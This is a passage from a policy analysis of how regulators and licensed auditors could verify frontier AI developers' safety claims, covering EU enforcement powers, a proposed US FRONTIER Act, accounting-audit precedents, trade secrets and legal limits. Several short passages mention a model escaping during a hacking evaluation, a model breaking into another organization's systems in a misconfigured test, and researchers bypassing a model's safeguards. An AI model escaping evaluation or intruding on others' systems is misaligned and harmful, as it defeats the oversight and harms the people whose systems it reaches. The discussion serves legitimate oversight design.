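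Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a demand, whether intentionally or negligently. A developer with $30 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $900 million for a careless error. The July FRONTIER Act would not punish the same error in a transparency report, because it punishes only knowing falsehoods.

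Enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models and will reach those on the market before August 2025 a year later, according to PPC Land. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records. These rules deal with many of the ways in which voluntary testing goes wrong:

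- **Depth.** Access may extend to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to everything that the developer's own employees can reach.
- **Speed.** The Commission's decision sets a deadline and can specify how fast the interface must respond and how many requests it must handle. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.
- **Secrecy.** The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.
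- **Independence.** Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to the choice.

Suppose the Commission doubted claim 3. It could use Article 91 to demand the developer's test requests and grading records. If these didn't settle the question, it could order access for its experts, who would send several hundred new requests with the logging off. If the rate was 8%, the Commission could open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer would have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and experts could normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to impose a fine.

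That is too slow to protect anyone from a dangerous model, so the regulation also allows interim measures. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on first evidence of a violation, before it opens proceedings.

If a model broke out during a hacking evaluation while the developer's logging was switched off, the developer might have no record of where it went. The evaluators would therefore need to keep complete logs of their own.

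The powers are four months old, and it is not yet clear whether American developers will hand over weights or fight the first demand in court. A developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for an evaluation or approval, and the Commission probably has no power over a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

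## Using licensed private auditors in place of government inspectors

The July FRONTIER Act would leave almost all checking to private firms that developers choose and pay, whereas EU law allows officials to run tests. The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

### What the auditor and the IVO could see

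The U.S. House of Representatives text would give both firms "timely access" to records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. A developer that refuses could be fined up to $1 million a day. The private firms would therefore have a stronger right to the evidence than the Under Secretary, because developers face no fine for refusing the Under Secretary's requests.

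The annual auditor would be well placed to check claim 4, that the invented developer reviewed its model before internal use, because it could read the login records and question the reviewers. An IVO could rerun the tests behind claims 2 and 3 (the biological-weapons score and the 2% safeguard failure rate) if the "systems" it may access include the model. They probably do, but the access clause doesn't mention models or weights. Section 9 of the same bill mentions both when it forbids states to require access to them, so a developer's lawyer could argue that Congress deliberately left them out of the access clause. Adding "models, model weights and source code" to the clause would remove that argument. Neither firm would help with claim 1, because a company that reports its training as below the threshold would not have to hire either.

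| | Annual auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Federal license | No | Yes |
| Limits the developer may impose | Security rules, including no notes, no copies and reading only on its premises | Reasonable rules, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information |
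| Must report limits on its access | No | Yes |
| Reports | Yearly, to the developer | At least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| Must refer imminent danger | No | Within 72 hours |
| Immunity from lawsuits | No | Yes, with a narrow exception |

The annual auditor has the weaker position. A developer's restrictions must serve to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the bill doesn't require them to be reasonable. A ban on notes makes sense for weapons-test questions, but if the developer applied it to everything, the auditor would have to write a signed report from memory. The report must describe the "nature of the information reviewed", so it might mention access logs without disclosing that the auditor saw only one week of them. An IVO would have to disclose that limit.

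### The standard an IVO applies

An independent verification organization (IVO) decides whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and nobody could tell from the developer's records which was right. Suppose one expects $100 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the other expects $60 billion in benefits and a 4% chance of the same catastrophe, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model fails.

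Each applicant for a license proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate. Developers could then choose among the approved firms and would have reason to prefer the one with the least strict methods. This is a bigger problem for judgments about acceptable risk than for factual checks, because two competent firms should agree on a fact such as when someone first logged in.

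### Reports and referrals

An IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives the opinion within 30 days of the original report. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

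The 72-hour deadline for imminent danger runs from the moment the IVO "determines" that the danger exists. If one of its engineers finds alarming evidence on Monday and the lead partner takes two weeks to accept it, the IVO still has three more days. The bill's rule for developers' incident reports is better because the deadline runs from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. The same wording would work here.

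The annual auditor has no duty to warn anyone. If the auditor found that a developer had dropped a promised safeguard, the Under Secretary might first learn of this from a redacted report, up to 30 days after the developer received its copy.

### Immunity and loss of license

If a model that an IVO had approved caused $5 billion in damage, nobody could recover the loss from the IVO, even if it had knowingly lied. The only exception to its immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes that term from a 2005 law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's files until a judge had considered a motion to dismiss.

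Auditors probably need some immunity from liability, because a firm with 50 employees could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and few insurers would cover them. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main things that make private auditors careful, and the bill does little to replace it. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers.

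The remaining threat to an IVO is losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if, for example, the IVO loses its independence, or if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO can avoid revocation on the second ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. It would therefore have good reason to list every conceivable weakness, and the Under Secretary might not be able to tell from a long list which ones were urgent.

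Revocation would also be hard to use in a small market. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, leaving four large firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million and promises of reform. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large auditor. An Under Secretary with only two working IVOs would have the same worry. Fines, bans on individual partners and limits on new clients would be easier to impose.

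### The sponsors' case and its weak points

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a document on the June draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same innovative methods as the developers. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the IVO idea with colleagues at the organization Fathom, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that Congress can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests because adequate tests don't exist yet. Hadfield writes that someone has to invent them quickly and rebuild them as models improve, and that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to that work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

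The argument for private auditors is strong when the work requires new tests. METR found the faked logs at OpenAI even though the company limited its investigation, and nothing suggests that a government office would have done better at that point. The argument is much weaker for checking facts, such as whether a review date matches a login record. That takes access and patience, and civil servants in other industries routinely do similar work.

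A competitive market of private auditors doesn't exist yet. Hadfield credits METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work, but describes them as small organizations that rely on whatever access they can negotiate. Khan points out that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

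The bill's timetable makes the shortage worse, because the one-year deadline for hiring an IVO starts when the first IVO is licensed, even if that firm can serve only one developer. The bill requires a yearly GAO report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, but it has no fallback if there are too few. Congress could let the government do the assessment whenever no independent firm is available.

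With so few developers, an IVO would also depend heavily on each client. An IVO with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income if one left. The bill forbids the annual auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The developer could still decline to rehire an auditor whose report it disliked. Regulations would later set the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest.

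### How accountants came under public inspection

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet the firm approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and its staff shredded Enron documents as the investigation advanced. If a client that small could have so much influence, an IVO that depended on one developer for half its income would be much more vulnerable to pressure.

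At the time, accounting firms supervised each other through peer review. In early January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte. That summer, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced the system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly those that look risky and some at random. They read the auditor's working papers, which record what it checked and found, and question the team that did the work. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion but don't normally redo the audit, so a deficiency doesn't mean that the client's accounts were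 wrong. The board publishes these findings but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

In 2023, inspectors found that financial auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and at the four largest US firms it fell from 26% to 20%. These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, these failures occurred despite detailed accounting standards and more than a century of practice, which AI auditors don't have.

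Auditors seem to do worse when nobody inspects them. China blocked inspections by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, until 2022, when it allowed them because a US law threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The PCAOB first inspected two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined.

Inspectors can also lose their independence. KPMG hired PCAOB employees who brought or obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff improved the files for those audits before inspectors arrived. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges. An AI office should tell only a few people what it plans to inspect, and should bar its inspectors from joining an IVO or a developer for a year or two after they leave.

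The board has come under political pressure. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The board's chair left that July. In early 2026 the SEC replaced most of the board's members and approved a budget for it about 9% smaller than the previous year's.

In accounting, the SEC can also subpoena a company if the PCAOB's inspectors suspect that it deceived its auditor. The July bill would give the Under Secretary no such power, so an investigation could go no further than an IVO's file.

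### What an AI administrator would need over auditors

The administrator would need the auditors' working papers, and the auditors would need permission to make them. Germer (2026) warns in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Under the July bill, officials can get an IVO's supporting materials on request, but they get only the report from an annual auditor. If security is a concern, the auditor could keep its notes on a locked computer at the developer's office, where officials could read them, and send the administrator a cryptographic hash of each file.

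The administrator should also be able to repeat the auditors' tests. If an IVO ran 20 tests and did four badly, officials who repeated five at random would have about a 72% chance of picking at least one bad test. The July bill leaves repeat tests to IVOs, but the Under Secretary could probably order them from a different IVO, because the access clause covers "an IVO" rather than only the one the developer retained.

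A power to assign auditors would address the conflict of interest directly, and good experimental evidence supports it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their pollution actually exceeded it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants also cut their pollution.

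Some of that effect came from the repeat measurements and the second-year bonuses for accuracy, so assignment alone might achieve less. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. But the experiment changed the same arrangement that the July bill would create, in which a company picks and pays its own auditor.

Rotating auditors is a milder way to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The PCAOB considered making companies change firms, but dropped the idea after the House voted in 2013 to forbid it. A new firm needs time to learn how a client works, which is a serious drawback when the client is an AI developer. A single three-year term would give an independent verification organization (IVO) time to learn the developer's systems, and it would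 have no renewal to gain by pleasing the developer. If only two or three IVOs existed, the administrator could stagger their terms.

A statute could say:

> The Under Secretary may inspect any auditor or IVO that works for a frontier developer, may examine and copy its working papers wherever it keeps them, and may repeat any of its tests. The developer shall provide the access this requires. No developer may prevent an auditor or IVO from recording the evidence for its findings. The Under Secretary shall assign an IVO to each very large frontier developer for a single term of three years and pay it from fees charged to developers. An auditor or IVO that withholds papers or makes a materially false report is liable for a civil penalty.

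### The White House accord and the Illinois rule

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

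Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to each hire an auditor, form an internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

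Under these deadlines, an auditor hired in December could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. If the auditor helped write those standards, it would later be judging its own work. The findings go to the company's board, so a disclosure administrator could learn of them only if the company chose to share them. Two weeks before the signing, ARI and its allies warned the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

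Illinois has gone further than the accord: SB 315 legally requires an outside evaluation. The July bill would replace that evaluation with the federal annual audit, and Illinois could not demand a better one if developers stopped their auditors from taking notes.

### Grading an audit by its evidence

By early 2027, several developers may be able to call themselves independently audited, although one auditor may have spent a week reading policies and another may have spent six months testing models. Accountants already distinguish between an audit, which gives a positive opinion on a company's accounts, and a cheaper review, which reports only that the accountant noticed nothing wrong.

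*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to the outside testing that developers already commission. The fourth uses continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

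One grade for a whole audit could still mislead, because an auditor may test one claim thoroughly and accept another on trust. The administrator could require a grade for each claim, based on the evidence behind it:

| Evidence the auditor relied on | Claim 3: safeguards let through 2% | Claim 4: review came before internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statements | The safety team gave the figure | A manager described the review |
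| The developer's records | The auditor read the test requests and the grading | The auditor compared the review date with the login records |
| Evidence outside the developer's control | The auditor sent fresh requests to the released product | The auditor checked those records against fingerprints held by an outside custodian |

An auditor could reach the bottom row for claim 3 today with an ordinary customer account. It could reach that row for claim 4 only if the developer had been sending fingerprints of its logs to a custodian before the review.

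## How developers resist and what a statute can do about it

Most large developers now ask Congress for some kind of federal oversight, but they disagree about who should test models and what should happen after a bad result. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which published the most detailed plans, proposes giving officials subpoena power or a right of entry.

### What the companies accept and oppose

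In its June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces and annotates clause by clause, OpenAI accepts annual audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and mandatory CAISI testing before release. Certified assessors would also periodically review models that a developer uses only internally. In return, OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws on the same risks, and it opposes letting CAISI block a release. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead this testing because no state can fully match its expertise and access.

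Anthropic (2026) accepts more serious consequences. Its framework would give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, and a government agency might eventually take over the evaluator's role. The agency could seek to block a dangerous model, but in one version of the plan it could do so only by suing, and never on the basis of its own risk assessment. Suppose officials reran the tests behind claim 3 and found a failure rate of 8% instead of 2%. They could accuse the developer of making a misleading statement, but their result alone would not let them ask a court to stop the release.

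Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's plan would at least exempt small rivals, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

Google prefers an industry-backed organization under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits, as Walker (2026) proposes in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, as one model. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July, and the White House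 was soon reviewing a plan of the same type.

The comparison with FINRA implies stronger powers than Google's summary describes. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which requires members to hand over records and testify, and can expel those that refuse. An AI body with the same powers could demand more than the Under Secretary could under the July FRONTIER Act, but one that only verified voluntary audits would learn nothing about a developer that declined to be audited.

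In June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to voluntary federal review of its most capable models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). It did sign the White House accord on outside auditors in September.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the June draft but was concerned about its audit requirements, Roll Call reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. That position leaves little room for checks before release. Federal lobbying filings add little because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not the changes it wanted.

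Few of these companies openly oppose inspection itself, and they may not need to. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators can easily leave out a power that no developer already accepts, even if nobody argues against it.

### Trade secrets

A developer can fairly say that nobody can undo a leak. A training method that took years to find may fit on two pages, and an official who has read them can take the idea to a competitor without copying anything. Khan points out that a credible government evaluator has to hire people from the leading labs, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Some of those hires will later return to work at the labs.

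The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to get its pesticides registered, and objected to the agency's power to publish the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. Whether it does depends on the statutory terms in force when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property. After 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use companies' data, so Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted on those terms.

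An AI statute should therefore specify in advance what the office may publish and who else may see the records. But such notice may not be enough to justify publishing real secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a special government benefit and refused to treat selling raisins the same way. A developer would argue that selling software is more like selling raisins. The safer course is to let officials see secrets but publish only their findings.

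Existing law already protects much of what officials would collect. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, with up to a year in prison. It does not cover most contractors, who would probably do some of the testing. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from public requests, but the office might have to defend each refusal in court. Congress can close both gaps:

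> The Under Secretary may use records obtained under this Act only to verify disclosures, enforce this Act or refer a suspected crime. Trade secrets in those records are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code. This exemption does not cover the Under Secretary's findings. Section 1905 of title 18 applies to contractors and outside experts as it does to federal employees. A person who has seen a developer's trade secrets under this Act may not work for a competing developer for one year.

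The one-year ban would make hiring harder, so the office might need to pay people during that year.

Some confidentiality terms would prevent verification. Anthropic would bar evaluators from copying or keeping proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. If an inspector could not write down a model's size, nobody could later check the estimate of its training computation. The statute should protect these details from disclosure but let officials keep them.

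### Security

In 2015 the government revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An AI office that kept model weights or weapons-test results from eight developers would be a better target for hackers than any one of those developers.

Outside testers can also cause harm by accident. In one of Irregular's misconfigured tests, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organization's systems, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026).

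These are good reasons to restrict how officials get access, but they don't justify refusing it. Officials can check all five claims without taking a copy of the weights. The statute could require them to run tests on the developer's servers, ban them from removing weights, and let them keep dangerous results only on isolated government computers. Evaluators should also have to meet security standards that match their level of access, as Anthropic proposes.

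To keep the test questions secret, the two sides could record each session in an encrypted log that neither can open alone. They would open the log together if the model escaped.

### Free speech

Developers would probably cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to challenge a duty to publish. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state published the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

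A developer could make the same argument against a law that forced it to publish an opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. Courts are more lenient when a law requires disclosure of only uncontroversial facts about a product, such as a test score and the number of attempts allowed.

A demand for evidence is easier to defend if the evidence stays confidential, but confidentiality is not always enough. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court held that California probably could not make online businesses write assessments of how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. Those businesses had to write new opinions for the government, whereas a company can hand over an existing log or email without expressing a view.

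The statute should therefore direct officials to ask for existing records and measurements wherever possible. If Congress also requires developers to publish risk assessments, it should add a severability clause so that the powers to demand evidence survive if a court strikes down the duty to publish. Officials should need a judge's approval to demand a developer's communications with journalists, lobbyists or political groups, because these are rarely relevant to a test score.

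### Delay and cost

A month's delay is expensive when a competing product may appear within weeks. A developer that expected to earn $10 million a day from a new model would lose $300 million if officials delayed its release for 30 days. Small companies have a different worry. Khan compares audits and mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to compete with the largest developers.

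Time limits would address much of this if they applied to both sides. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer automatically gets permission to release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Congress could allow CAISI one extension of, say, 15 days, and require it to justify the extension by explaining in writing what remained to be tested. The developer would then know the latest date the review could end.

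A single point of contact would reduce the work of answering requests. The July bill already requires a contact person, and the statute should set that person a deadline for a first reply, such as five business days. The office should also name one official for each developer to coordinate requests so that two teams do not demand the same records.

### When the government misuses its powers

The most serious objection is that officials might use these powers to punish a company for its politics. Two recent cases suggest that developers are right to worry.

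In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the press, reported that companies' advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records, and federal courts blocked both demands as likely retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand covering 20 categories, including the group's budgets, its methods for judging news sources and its communications with other organizations. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the FTC left out the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

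A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the article. In October the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to lift the order while the FTC appealed. It reasoned that Media Matters probably did not have to wait for the FTC to seek enforcement before suing, as recipients usually do, because the demand was already causing harm. Other groups had stopped talking to Media Matters, and its editors had held back from reporting on the FTC. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual.

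In May 2026, after a dispute lasting almost a year, Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement with the FTC. By its account, the FTC withdrew the demand, promised never to send a similar one and confirmed in writing that the group was not a target.

Days earlier, the Supreme Court had made such challenges easier. It held unanimously in *First Choice v. Davenport* that a state subpoena for donor information could cause a First Amendment injury even before a court had enforced it, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). Such an injury lets the recipient challenge the subpoena in federal court but doesn't make the subpoena invalid. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* advises that recipients still need facts that show concrete harm or an overbroad demand.

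A developer that had criticized the administration might find retaliation harder to prove than Media Matters did. The judge in that case could consider hostile public statements by the FTC's chairman and senior staff, and more careful officials would not make such statements. A statute therefore needs limits that apply even without proof of motive.

The second case is the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which restricted access to the models rather than demanding evidence. The department's letter of June 12, 2026 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel. Commerce relied on a 2018 export law and on rules about foreign military intelligence. It had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and three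 of its advisory opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The government did have a safety concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Anthropic statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

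Commerce did not initially publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this fed speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary testing program.

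The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. The episode gives developers a reason to withhold evidence, since an honest answer about a weak safeguard could lead to a secret order with no hearing. It is also a good argument for a statute because, as Bullock points out, the government was improvising with powers that nobody had designed for AI models. Refusing to give an AI office clear powers would leave Commerce free to try the same thing again.

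### Limits on the powers and what they cost in speed

Every demand should state which disclosure officials are checking, which provision authorizes the demand, and why they chose that developer. The reason could be a specific fact or a random selection plan. Writing this down might take a day. It could also reveal to the company what officials suspect, so officials should be able to give sensitive details to a judge under seal.

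Review by a judge takes more time. If a developer had five business days to object and the judge had ten to rule, a contested demand would take about three weeks, plus any appeal. That delay does little harm to a check of last quarter's records if the company has to preserve them. It would ruin an unannounced visit, so officials should get a warrant beforehand without telling the company. If a model seems dangerous now, officials should issue the order first and a judge should review it afterward. Anthropic suggests provisional measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

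Reports to Congress would take almost no time to prepare. Twice a year, the office could list how many demands, visits and tests each developer had received, on what grounds, and how often a court had narrowed them. If one of eight developers had received half the demands, members could ask why, though there might be a good reason, such as a recent escape. But a report would come too late to help a company that officials had already mistreated.

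Tax law offers another safeguard. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The same rule for AI inspections would not slow them down at all. Together, the limits might read:

> Each demand shall identify the disclosure under review, the provision that authorizes the demand, and either the facts that prompted it or the neutral plan under which the Under Secretary selected the developer. The developer may object in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia within five business days. The developer shall produce undisputed records on time and deposit disputed records with the court under seal. The court shall rule within ten business days. No official of the Executive Office of the President may ask the Under Secretary to begin or end a review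 of a particular developer.

To deposit the disputed records, the company has to collect them while the judge decides, so officials could have them within hours of a ruling. Some cases would still take longer because Congress cannot punish a judge who misses the ten-day deadline.

### Tactics of delay

A developer can frustrate a demand without refusing it. The table lists the signs to look for and the remedies a statute could provide.

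| Tactic | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | The list of test runs jumps from number 212 to 260, or cloud records show jobs missing from it | A sworn statement of how the company read each request and what it left out |
| Late production | Policies and press releases arrive first, and key employees' messages last | A separate deadline for each item, with the most important first |
| Overbroad redaction | Black bars cover dates, headings or text that is already public | A full copy for the office and a quick ruling on what the public may see |
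| Privilege claims | Engineers copied a lawyer on routine messages but asked no legal question | A judge reads a random sample of the withheld documents |
| Lawsuit | The company sues just before the deadline and objects to every item | One court, a short timetable and prompt delivery of undisputed records |

Developers can also interpret publication requirements narrowly. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices in general terms. An administrator can spot such a document by asking whether it would still make sense with another company's name on it. A statute can address this by letting the administrator set minimum content by regulation, such as the score that triggers each safeguard.

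Fines alone may not stop developers from handing over records late. A developer that expected to earn $10 million a day from a model would rather pay $1 million a day for withholding records than risk delaying the model's release. If the law requires testing before release, the testing period should not start until the developer has delivered the records the testers need.

An annual audit might not catch excessive redaction. Khan notes that the audit in OpenAI's plan checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its public report is complete. Khan recommends filing an unredacted version with a regulator and having someone rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic proposes that the independent evaluator comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. That would embarrass a company that hid too much, but would not by itself reveal the missing text.

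Privilege claims are harder to check because officials cannot read the documents. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers on sensitive emails so that the emails would look privileged, which Google denied. A judge could help settle such disputes by reading a random sample of the withheld documents. If a developer withheld 2,000 documents and 20 of the 50 sampled were not privileged, it probably withheld about 800 wrongly. The judge could then order the developer to review the whole set again at its own expense.

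Officials should not treat a lawsuit as a sign of guilt, since some who sue have good reason to, as Media Matters did. Honest companies also misread requests and miss deadlines, especially the first time. The office can judge excuses better by comparing developers. If seven of them deliver an index of their tests within ten days and the eighth says it needs two months, the eighth should have to show a judge what makes its records different.

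## Whether disclosures can be verified without authority to test models

A developer's records, even if complete and delivered on time, show the administrator only the developer's own tests. That may be enough if the administrator's job is to establish whether developers told the truth, but an administrator who has to find out whether a model is dangerous will eventually want to run it.

### Three positions on testing

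The argument for relying on records and interviews is that SB 53 punishes developers for making false statements and breaking their own frameworks, but not for building a dangerous model. A California State Assembly analysis of an early version noted that the bill set no standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain them. On this view, a developer that reports a test score of 38 has complied if the model scored 38, and the test log will show whether it did.

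In Congress, Rep. Jay Obernolte comes closest to this position. His July FRONTIER Act gave officials documents but no right to run a model. He still described it as requiring "independent evaluation", Ripon Advance reported, and private verifiers would have assessed the largest developers. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's "trust but verify" approach partly because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy. But they call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

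Others think that an office that cannot test models could check only whether a company's paperwork is consistent. If the logs, the minutes and the published report all rest on the same mistake, the developer would still pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without third-party verification, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which first outlined that approach, as finding that "transparency alone is insufficient". That report's example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for independent evaluation and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

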